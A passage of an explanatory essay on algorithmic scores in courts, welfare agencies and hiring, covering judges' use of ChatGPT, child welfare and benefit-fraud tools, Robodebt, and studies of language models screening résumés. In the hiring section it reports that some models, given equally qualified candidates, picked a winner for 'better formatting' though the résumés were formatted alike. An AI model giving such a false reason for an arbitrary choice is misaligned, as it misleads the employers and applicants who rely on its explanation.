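The claim about formalism is less convincing when scores are only advisory. A judge can read a score and then interpret the law as she thinks best, just as she can with a psychologist's report. Pruss also accepts that judges considered the risk of reoffending long before algorithms existed, and that nobody has measured how much the tools distort sentencing in practice. Virginia's results suggest that the effect there was limited, because judges kept making large allowances for youth. They would not have done so if the scores had persuaded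 them that punishment is only for controlling crime.

A court could also use a score without abandoning desert, by setting the longest sentence the crime deserves and consulting the score only when deciding whether to go below it. Virginia's policy for nonviolent offenders came close to this by using low scores to recommend alternatives to incarceration. Its policy for sex offenders instead used high scores to raise the upper end of the recommended range.

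### Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means

Some judges have also consulted language models about the meaning of words. In a case that a US appeals court decided in May 2024, a client had sued a landscaper, James Snell, after a girl was injured on a ground-level trampoline he had installed in the client's backyard. Snell's insurance covered his "landscaping", but the insurer refused to defend him because it did not think that installing a trampoline counted (Branch, 2024, *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*). US judges often read contracts and laws by their ordinary meaning, as an ordinary speaker of English would understand them.

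The court did not have to decide what "landscaping" means because Snell had stated in his insurance application that his work did not include building recreational equipment, and under Alabama law the application was part of the policy, according to JD Supra. But Judge Kevin Newsom had already spent "hours and hours (and hours)" on the question. He had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and found the answer more sensible than he had expected, as Greenberg Traurig's *11th Circuit Concurrence Makes Modest Proposal* recounts. In a separate opinion, he suggested that judges might treat such answers as additional data points.

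Newsom defends the use of language models on the grounds that they learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. He thinks they can therefore predict how people ordinarily use words. Researchers can check this, unlike the fairness of a penalty, by asking many people what they understand by a phrase and comparing their answers with a model's.

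*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on 138 invented insurance disputes. More than 1,300 American speakers of English had already judged whether the policy covered the loss, with about 30 answers per dispute. The researchers put every dispute to 15 language models in nine wordings. Some wordings swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered.

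The model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. This overstates the problem somewhat, because some of the questions were awkward even for people, such as whether one disagrees that John is not covered. GPT-4, one of the strongest models in the test, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Its answers to the plain yes-or-no question matched the human majority 83% of the time, after the researchers adjusted the cut-off to fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time.

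Some of GPT-4's errors were large. In one dispute, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that she was covered, but only 17% of people agreed.

All these models are now old, and current ones may be much more consistent. But before relying on any model, a court would still need to know whether rewording a question changes the answer. Otherwise, a lawyer could try different wordings until one produced a helpful answer, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". They also doubt Newsom's assumption that a model's definition of a word summarises how people use it. The model may instead be repeating what dictionaries and online forums say about the word.

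Defenders answer that a model need not be perfect if it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. A judge who wants a particular result can already look for a dictionary that supports it. The comparison is reasonable, but the models in this test would have been easier to misuse than dictionaries, because rewording a question is easier than finding another dictionary.

Suppose a future model predicted ordinary usage perfectly, and 55% of people considered the trampoline landscaping. A chatbot that answered "yes" would hide the disagreement of the other 45%. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this ambiguity collapse. A judge who saw the exact split would still have to decide how it should affect her ruling. She could rule for Snell because the insurer wrote the policy and could have been clearer, or for the insurer because the majority was too small to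 justify reading the policy that broadly. She would also have to decide whether to ask the general public or people who buy and sell landscaping. These choices depend on what is fair to both sides.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that judges who rely on models give the companies that design them the authority to decide what words mean. Newsom's use of ChatGPT is a weak example, because he disclosed it in a signed opinion and the outcome of the case did not depend on it. Anyone who disagreed could repeat the question and criticise the answer. He was more open than a judge at a pretrial hearing who cites a risk score as the reason for a decision she would have made anyway.

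The defence that models track ordinary usage is weaker for some newer proposals. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe experiments with "silicon reasonable persons", in which language models stand in for the imaginary reasonable person whose conduct sets the legal standard of care. A model trained on people's writing might accurately predict how most landscapers would secure a trampoline. If most of them were careless, a court that adopted the prediction as its standard would excuse their carelessness.

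## Welfare: scores, thresholds and computed debts

A judge who disagrees with a risk score can set it aside, and many do. Welfare agencies handle far more cases than courts, and they often use a calculation to decide who gets a training place or an investigator's visit before anyone has met the person. Its effect on the outcome depends on what consequences the agency attaches to the number and whether anyone can question it.

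### Austria: the same prediction, two opposite policies

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced a model in 2018 that would decide how much help each jobseeker got. It used the records of earlier jobseekers to estimate each person's chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months, and their chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years. Subsidised jobs did not count. The AMS planned to sort people into three groups, although advisers could overrule the model.

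| Group | Cut-off | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High chance | Short-term chance above 66% | Little, since these people should find work by themselves |
| Middle | Everyone else | Most of the training and other costly help |
| Low chance | Long-term chance below 25% | Cheaper counselling from outside organisations |

A jobseeker with a 26% long-term chance of finding work might be offered an expensive course, while someone with a 24% chance would normally be sent to a counselling service. The AMS argued that its money did the most good in the middle group. This factual claim may be true, but the model did not test it, because it predicted who would find work, not who would gain from a course.

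Even with good evidence about courses, the AMS would have to choose, as homelessness services do, between the people in greatest need and those who would gain most. Someone who puts need first could use the same probabilities to justify the reverse policy, spending most on the group below 25%.

The formula's inputs caused a separate argument. In one version the developers published, being a woman lowered the estimated chance of work, and caring for a relative or child lowered it further, but only for women. If a man's chance was 50%, an otherwise identical woman's was about 46.5%, or about 43% if she had caring duties. The AMS defended this as an accurate picture of the labour market. It may well have been accurate, but the effect on a particular woman would still have depended on the cut-offs. A slightly lower estimate would have brought her more help if it moved her from the high group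 to the middle, and less if it moved her from the middle to the low.

The courts have concentrated on legal authority. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority ordered the AMS to stop using the model from January 2021, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned the order that December. In December 2023, two weeks after the EU court's SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court set aside that ruling and sent the case back for the lower court to establish how far advisers' decisions depended on the calculation. The answer could determine whether the system was lawful, but not whether 25% is the right cutoff for offering expensive training.

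### Allegheny County: design choices that act as policy

The Austrian cut-offs were easy to recognise as policy, but many choices inside a model look like technical details. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group audited the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Allegheny County's 1-to-20 child welfare score. They argued that its developers had made policy through several such choices.

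One choice was how to score a household with several children. The tool scores each child and gives the household the highest result, so large families tend to score higher. If 15% of children score 18 or more and siblings' scores are independent, a household with one child has a 15% chance of reaching 18 and a household with four has a 48% chance. Siblings' scores are not independent, so the real increase is smaller. Using the average instead would have favoured large families over small ones in which a single child is in danger. The auditors also objected to the use of facts that a parent can never change, such as having once been in the juvenile justice system, and to the tool's reliance on public records, which hold more about families who use public services than about those who pay for private ones.

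In a review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that the software selects "investigate" by default when a household scores 18 to 20 and has a child under 16. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the default is to dismiss the report. In both cases, the worker sees a label such as "high-risk protocol" instead of the number. A report on a household that scores 12 is therefore dismissed by default if the youngest child is seven, but not if the youngest is six. The age cutoff is a sensible way to be more careful with small children, but it also reflects the county's choice about which mistakes it would rather make.

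The county has also changed what the tool predicts. The first version predicted both whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the family again. Later versions predict only removal, because a high score for repeated reports could reflect things other than serious abuse. For example, a family with a hostile neighbour might well have scored higher under the first version.

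The county defends the tool mainly by its results. Before 2016, workers investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. This comparison favours the tool because it uses the tool's own definition of risk. The county also cites an estimate by Rittenhouse and colleagues that the tool cut the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children in the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

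This is a serious reply to the charge that the tool makes racial disparities worse, but it does not answer every criticism of the tool's design, because the results also depend on the workers. Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the tool alone would have produced a gap of about 20 points between Black and white children, and that workers' decisions reduced it to 9. A smaller racial gap also does not show that the highest score among a household's children is the right score for the household.

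The county is least convincing where it treats disagreement as misunderstanding. It describes a study by Stapleton and colleagues, who held discussion groups with 35 parents, social workers, lawyers and others. Participants mostly disliked the tools, and the county remarks that their concerns "did not appear justified". Some of those concerns were factual, such as the belief that the tools increase racial bias, and can be checked against evidence. But participants also said that the money would be better spent on families and that affected families should have more say in how agencies use such tools, and data on investigation rates can't refute those views.

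### Douglas County: caseworkers who discount the number

Critics of scoring often assume that officials will defer to a number. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of abuse or neglect. The county had randomly given some teams access to a risk score from 1 to 20. Those teams were supposed to form an initial view of the case, look at the score, and then make a final decision.

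The score, from 1 to 20, estimated the risk that a court would place the child outside the home within two years. The software calculated it from 460 facts in past records, without using the new allegation. The scale was easy to misread. Children who scored below 9 had a less than 5% chance of placement, and even those who scored 20 had only a 35% chance. The screen also displayed these percentages, but caseworkers discussed only the scores.

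Caseworkers mostly ignored middling scores. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another thought scores in that range were useless because the team had to choose between investigating and dismissing. The caseworkers could have followed the threshold rule by agreeing on a placement risk above which they would investigate, but the researchers saw no team do so.

When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually looked for reasons to discount it. They said the software gave too much weight to old records, or could not account for a recent divorce or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. One team dismissed a report despite a score of 19, arguing that the child had food and soap and had got home from school safely. The researchers found only two instances in which a high score changed a decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider cuts that might have come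 from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about dismissing an allegation of sexual abuse just because the child already had an open case.

The transcripts also show caseworkers making their own value judgments. They did not think a parent's regular drinking justified an investigation unless it endangered the child, for example if the parent drove her while drunk. The transcripts are direct evidence against displacement because they record what the caseworkers weighed.

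Caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their own judgment, and one said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". Like the pretrial judges who cited scores selectively, they could leave a meeting more confident without having learned anything.

The statistical evidence from the meetings is weaker than the evidence in the transcripts. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, but they had so few cases that their estimate is compatible with a ten-point rise in the score increasing the odds of an investigation by almost 80%. The meetings also took place soon after the tool was introduced, the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, and some admitted they had not read the training materials.

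The transcripts came from a larger trial in which teams decided half of the reports with the score and half without, as the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aide* explains. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. Discussions in the trial were also a little shorter when teams had the score. Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?* that disruption from COVID-19 and the way the county assigned cases left the trial too small to show whether children were better off.

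### Other counties, other effects

Scores had more influence in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised trial there with 4,752 referrals. When supervisors saw a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. People who give different weight to keeping families together could disagree about whether the fall in reports justifies the extra removals.

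Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool on 4,681 reported families in another Colorado county. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% when workers had access to the score, although the overall number of investigations did not change. Workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history and gave them more time to consider recent changes. In simulations, workers with the tool did better than the tool alone.

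This is the best evidence in favour of giving officials a score. It describes workers who used the number as information and still considered whether an investigation would help, which is what someone worried about scores displacing judgment would want. But these workers decided in teams of about five, could choose whether to consult the tool, and had information that it lacked. An official working alone through a long queue may have that extra information, but has neither of the other advantages.

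The effects may also change over time. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used about 130,000 observations to compare morning meetings, where workers saw scores, with afternoon meetings, where a technical limitation kept the software from displaying them. Workers with scores investigated fewer low-risk reports, but the effect was modest and faded. Vaithianathan helped develop tools of this kind, and a developer would rather find a larger effect.

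Staff turnover could increase workers' deference to a score, even if the score's influence otherwise fades over time. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of colleagues who had done the job before the tool existed. American child welfare caseworkers have spent less than two years in their positions on average, according to research cited in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*. A county that starts with caseworkers who know when to distrust a score could therefore have hardly any of them left a few years later.

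The same paper warns that a score can give workers' own biases a "veneer of standardization". The Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020) reports that the developers of the Douglas County tool tried four target outcomes before choosing removal from the home. Removal is a stronger sign of serious harm than a repeated phone call, but caseworkers' opinions influence who is removed. If caseworkers were too quick to worry about poor families in the past, the model would learn to predict that worry, and a new caseworker might mistake the score for an independent opinion.

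### Robodebt: a number with nobody to discount it

Caseworkers in Colorado could explain why a score of 19 did not fit a particular child. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no AI and made no predictions, largely removed the officials who might have done the same. From 2016 a government computer compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the computer spread the income in the tax record evenly over the period it covered, often a whole year, and calculated a debt.

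An invented example with simplified rates shows the mistake. A benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above $100 that a claimant earns in that fortnight. Leah has no work for 13 fortnights and claims the full $500 each time. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

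| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Leah's income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

Leah gets a bill for $5,850 even though she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage all year, but people who need benefits for part of a year rarely have one.

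This is mainly false precision about facts, since Leah's payslips would settle the question. But the scheme also contained a value judgment about who should suffer when evidence is missing. Officials had previously been more likely to ask employers for records before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, the claimant had to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips several years old, and owed the money if she failed. Someone could try to defend that choice on grounds of cost, but a bill for an exact sum doesn't show that anyone made a choice.

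In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

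A human reviewer with the time and authority to ask for payslips would have caught the error in Leah's case in minutes, but one instructed to accept the average would have sent her the same bill. Robodebt is also evidence that simple, inspectable rules do not protect people by themselves. Critics publicly explained the averaging error within months of the scheme's expansion, and the government kept using the method for more than two years.

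### Amsterdam: choosing fairness in the open

If the trouble with scores is that they hide value judgments, an agency that makes those judgments publicly should do better. Amsterdam came close to testing this with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025.

The city knew what had happened in Rotterdam and tried to avoid it. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age. City officials discussed several definitions of fairness and chose one under which wrongful investigations should be spread evenly across groups. They also consulted experts and the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes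 benefit recipients.

The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, even though nationality was not among its inputs. The developers changed how much weight each past case had in training, and the disparity shrank in their tests. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the ones that needed investigation. The city abandoned the model.

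Openness therefore did not produce a fair model, even by the city's chosen definition. Part of the failure was technical. Once a city has chosen what should be equal, developers still have to achieve that equality for applicants who differ from those in the training data.

Members of the Participation Council doubted that the city should score welfare applicants for suspicion at all, an objection about values that no adjustment to the model's weights would have met. Officials had asked how to distribute wrongful investigations fairly, which assumes that the city will use a model and that some people will be wrongly investigated because of it. The consultation revealed this disagreement, but the city went ahead with the trial without resolving it.

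Amsterdam still compares well with the other cases. The city had defined unfairness and usefulness in advance, so officials could recognise that the model had failed on both counts, and they stopped after a trial instead of after several years of claims against residents. Poor accuracy alone might have been enough to end the project. The council's objection would have been just as strong if the model had been accurate and fair by the city's definition, but officials could have ignored it much more easily.

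### The UK: selecting claims for review

In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" to choose cases for Targeted Case Review, its programme for checking Universal Credit claims (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). By November 2026 the department was running the trial that IBTimes UK reported, and researchers were warning that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

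The programme is large enough that how it selects claims matters. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) shows that it had reviewed more than a million claims by spring 2025 and aimed for 5,930 full-time reviewers. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson expect it to reach millions of claimants in the coming years (*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, 2026). Yet the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that reviewers found only 20% of the claims they checked in 2024–25 to be incorrect, fewer than the department had expected.

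That figure is a good reason to try a model. At a rate of 20%, reviewers have to check 1,000 claims to find 200 incorrect ones, so 800 people go through a needless review. If a model doubled the rate, reviewers could find the same 200 by checking 500 claims, and only 300 people would go through a needless review. Claimants as a whole would benefit, and so would the Treasury.

The model selects different claims depending on how success is defined. The department describes the programme's purpose as correcting errors in Universal Credit claims, but it has also set a target of saving £13.6 billion by March 2030. Correcting an underpayment costs money and does not help meet that target. A model that predicts any error and a model that predicts recoverable overpayments could both be accurate but would flag different people for review.

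An earlier model shows how the department handles such trade-offs. Since 2022 it has used machine learning to flag risky requests for advances, which are loans to new Universal Credit claimants. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that an internal analysis found the model disproportionately referred older people and non-UK nationals. In the fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, officials considered the statistical results alongside the scale of fraud, the safeguards and the effect of delays on claimants to judge whether the model was still "reasonable and proportionate".

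Publishing this reasoning allows people to dispute it. For example, the DWP has told MPs that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. Critics can argue that this is a small return for treating older people and foreigners with more suspicion, and supporters can reply that the model also deters organised fraud. Neither side could use a statistical test to determine how large a disparity the savings would justify.

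But such an argument needs figures, and whether anyone gets them can depend on the department's wording. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion investigators had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as age and race. The department's reply, published by UK Parliament, gave none of these figures. It said that AI does not refer claims "directly" and listed extra staff, new powers and savings targets.

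## Hiring: scoring who is "qualified"

Employers have no rulebook that defines "qualified", whereas a reviewer can check a benefit claim against the rules and find it correct or incorrect. Employers may want someone who produces a lot, helps colleagues, will grow into a bigger job or will still be there in three years, and these are often different people.

The meaning of "qualified" also varies between countries. Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026) explain in *AutoScreen-FW* that screening in Europe and the United States tends to compare a résumé with a job description, whereas many Japanese companies hire graduates for their potential. Application forms there ask questions such as what a student was most committed to at university, and recruiters read the answers for motivation, cooperativeness and the ability to learn. Xu and colleagues built a screening system for these forms. Companies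 rarely publish their standards, so the researchers took their criteria from careers advice, such as stating the conclusion first, concentrating on one strength and avoiding typos. A system can score these signs of good writing much more easily than it can score growth potential, and a busy recruiter might mistake a high score for writing as evidence of potential.

### Three candidates and two orders

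Suppose a software company marks three job applicants out of 100 on each of four qualities, and all twelve marks are accurate.

| | Output | Teamwork | Potential | Likely to stay | Score if output counts most | Score if potential counts most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 71 | 56 |
| Eli | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 67 | 64 |
| Farah | 50 | 80 | 90 | 50 | 60 | 72 |

The first score weights output at 50%, potential at 10%, and teamwork and staying in the job at 20% each. The second moves 30 percentage points from output to potential, which reverses the order.

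A much smaller change would do the same. With output at 41% and potential at 19%, Dana comes first and Farah last. With output at 35% and potential at 25%, Farah comes first and Dana last. In between, at 38% and 22%, Eli leads with 65.8 points to Dana's 65.0 and Farah's 64.8. So each of the three is the most qualified candidate under some reasonable weighting.

As with the homelessness agency's points, more facts would not settle which weights the company should use. It could also do without weights. A team that once suffered under a brilliant bully might reject anyone who scores below 60 for teamwork, which would rule out Dana however much she produced. If Chang is right that options can be on a par, there may be no best candidate.

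A company that decides how much weight to give each qualification can debate those decisions. If it asks a language model for a suitability score instead, it gets a number without having made them.

### Letting a language model do the weighing

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, including backend engineer and orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, a baseline résumé met every required qualification and nothing more. Seven others lacked one, two or three of the required qualifications, and seven more had extra qualifications that the employer preferred. The models judged the résumés in six formats: a shortlist-or-reject decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four.

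The 0–100 scores generally separated levels of qualification better than the pass/fail decisions did. Removing three required qualifications from a résumé lowered its average score over repeated runs in 93% to 100% of the jobs, depending on the model, but lowered the share of runs that shortlisted it in only 14% to 86%. With one required qualification removed, the ranges were 79% to 100% for scores and 0% to 71% for decisions. For a backend engineer job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the baseline résumé an average of 72, the version without three required qualifications 59.5, and the version with three more preferred qualifications 81.2, but it shortlisted all three every time.

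Part of this gap comes from the formats themselves. A pass/fail answer cannot show that one passing candidate is stronger than another, whereas Roy and colleagues counted any fall in the average score, however small. But an employer who calls a skill "required" presumably wants to know when it is missing, and the pass/fail answers often didn't show this. Replacing scores with pass/fail answers would therefore lose information and hide another value judgment, because the model would set the pass mark instead of the employer.

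The same score can go with different decisions in different models, though. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the cut-off that best reproduced its own shortlisting decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 65 therefore goes with shortlisting in the first two models and rejection in the other two. A company that changed models but kept its pass mark at 65 could change its hiring standard without anyone deciding to. The cut-offs only describe how each model's scores relate to its decisions, so they can't be used to decide how good an applicant ought to be.

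Asking a model to compare résumés avoids the need for a pass mark, but the order of the résumés affects its choice. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it came last. An employer could run every comparison in both orders and have a person review those with contradictory results, though this would take more work.

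The experiment also gives estimates of the models' hidden weights, which no hospital manager chose. For a hospital operations manager, GPT-OSS-120B took off about 15 points if the résumé lacked evidence of operational reporting and about 1 point if it lacked evidence of coordinating workflows. MiniMax-M3 took off about 5 and 7. If one applicant lacked only the first qualification and another lacked only the second, the two models would rank them in opposite orders. The estimates have no margins of error, so MiniMax-M3's two-point difference may be noise. It is harder to attribute to noise the fact that GPT-OSS-120B gave workflow coordination almost no weight while MiniMax-M3 gave it more than either of the other two required qualifications tested.

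### Tests with a known answer

To test whether a model screens well, researchers need pairs of résumés with an agreed winner. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) made such pairs from 186 real job advertisements. They had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications, then produce a stronger version with one to three preferred qualifications added and a weaker one with one to three required qualifications removed. Nine models then chose the better résumé in each pair or declined to choose. A model's criterion validity is the share of pairs in which it picks the better résumé.

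When the résumés differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right at least 98% of the time. When they differed by one, GPT-5 was right in 83% to 90% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini in 50% to 59%, depending on which model wrote the résumés. Most mistakes were refusals to choose, which do less harm if a person then reads both résumés. Validity was 9 percentage points lower on average with real résumés from an online forum. Newer models may well do better, but small differences will remain the hardest to judge, and many applicants for a popular job differ only slightly.

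Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates, where the right response was to decline to choose. Some models acknowledged the tie but then picked a winner for "better formatting", although the two résumés were formatted similarly. This is a small example of laundering, because the models gave a false technical reason for an arbitrary choice.

A model can often pick the better candidate and still be influenced by wording. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each. Chen and Xiao wrote every candidate's résumé in five ways: as bullet points, with more padding, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose and with the kind of scrambled layout that file conversion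 produces. Automatic checks removed the few versions that had gained or lost facts. The models scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores.

The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of the pairs with a known winner. But when both résumés changed from bullet points to another style, the outcome changed in 29.6% of its comparisons. For Mistral-7B the figures were 64.4% and 41.4%. Some of these changed outcomes matter little, because they include ties that became narrow wins and pairs of candidates designed to be equally good, and others may correct a mistake. All six models were small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial tools. An employer could cheaply repeat the test on its own tool.

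Scores can also be stable but inaccurate. A simple keyword-matching program changed only 4% of its comparisons, largely because the rewritten résumés kept many of the same phrases, but it put the stronger candidate first just 49% of the time.

### Why a "stronger" résumé settles so little

Castleman and colleagues define a stronger candidate as one who has every relevant qualification the other has, and at least one more. This makes the test fair to the models, but it also takes the weights out of the question. Suppose a tool multiplies each mark x by a weight w and adds up the results:

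score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

If one applicant's marks are all at least as high as another's, any set of non-negative weights will give her an overall score at least as high.

A fourth applicant at the software company who matched Dana's marks except for a higher score of 95 in output would beat Dana whether output counted for 50% or 20%. A tool that favours output and a tool that favours potential would both get every answer right on a test made of such pairs, yet they would rank Dana, Eli and Farah in opposite orders. As with easy moral questions, a good result on the test does not show which tool to trust when they disagree.

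Pairs of applicants with a clear winner are also uncommon when an employer cares about many qualities. If four qualities varied independently and nobody tied, one applicant would beat the other on all four in one out of eight random pairs. With ten qualities, it would be one in 512. Real qualities often go together, so clear winners are more common than that, but employers rarely need help choosing in those cases.

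Even the easy cases are open to some dispute. Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts to compare baseline résumés with versions that had one qualification added or removed, with the change highlighted. About 20% of the 186 judgments did not match the order the researchers intended. Some experts may have misread the pair, and others may have thought the extra qualification made no difference to the job. In both studies, the job description determined what counted as relevant, so somebody had made that value judgment before the test began.

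These tests are still worth running, because a model that often prefers the applicant who lacks a required skill should not screen anyone. Castleman and colleagues call their conditions necessary but not sufficient. An employer who reads "98% valid" on a supplier's website should take it to mean that the tool notices missing qualifications, and should still ask how the tool chooses when each applicant has a qualification the other lacks.

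### Workday and Eightfold

Two American lawsuits are testing what applicants can demand of the companies that sell such tools. Derek Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer turned him down. He is suing Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then shows the employer whether the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

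Workday told the court that it does not recommend applicants or predict how well they will do. The court replied that the company had failed to explain why reporting a match was not a way of assessing people. Both positions are understandable, because a count of overlapping skills only compares two documents, but a recruiter with 500 applications may well read "strong" as a verdict on the person. One word then replaces the several meanings of "qualified", an example of what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse.

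In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims in June 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's latest filings, from 10 November, which ask the court to break up the group. Workday argues that employers made all the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so only a comparison of rates could show whether the features made a difference.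 The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

To establish their case, the applicants must show a significant disadvantage for people over 40, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disadvantage. None of these steps requires the court to decide whether matching skills to a job posting is a good way to find qualified people.

The claim against Eightfold, another supplier, is about secrecy. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that the company scores applicants from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success", using factors such as work history, projected career path and "culture fit". It also alleges that Eightfold collects information applicants never supplied, including social media profiles, and that employers typically look only at people with high scores. Eightfold also labels some applicants "team player"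 or "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

The two applicants who brought the case, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, rely on a 1970 law written for credit reports and background checks. If Eightfold's scores count as consumer reports under that law, applicants must have a way to see and correct them. This would help someone whose profile listed the wrong employer or left out a degree. It would do less for someone with an accurate profile who objected to being turned down over "culture fit", because she would be disputing the criterion rather than the data.

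### What the rules make employers disclose

An employer could disclose how often a score is right, whether it favours some groups, or what it rewards. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is mostly about whether tools favour some groups. Employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants must have it audited for bias and publish a summary. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the published ratio is 0.75. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so it would not show the disadvantage that Mobley's group alleges. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but a state audit in December 2025 found weak enforcement (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

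A model can do well on a bias test while using almost any standard for who is qualified. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models more than 24,000 pairs of applications that were identical except for names typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved applications with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. That result is encouraging about names, but a model that approved applicants at random would also show no gap. A name test also misses criteria that disadvantage one group, such as a penalty for career breaks. New York's comparison of selection rates could detect such criteria.

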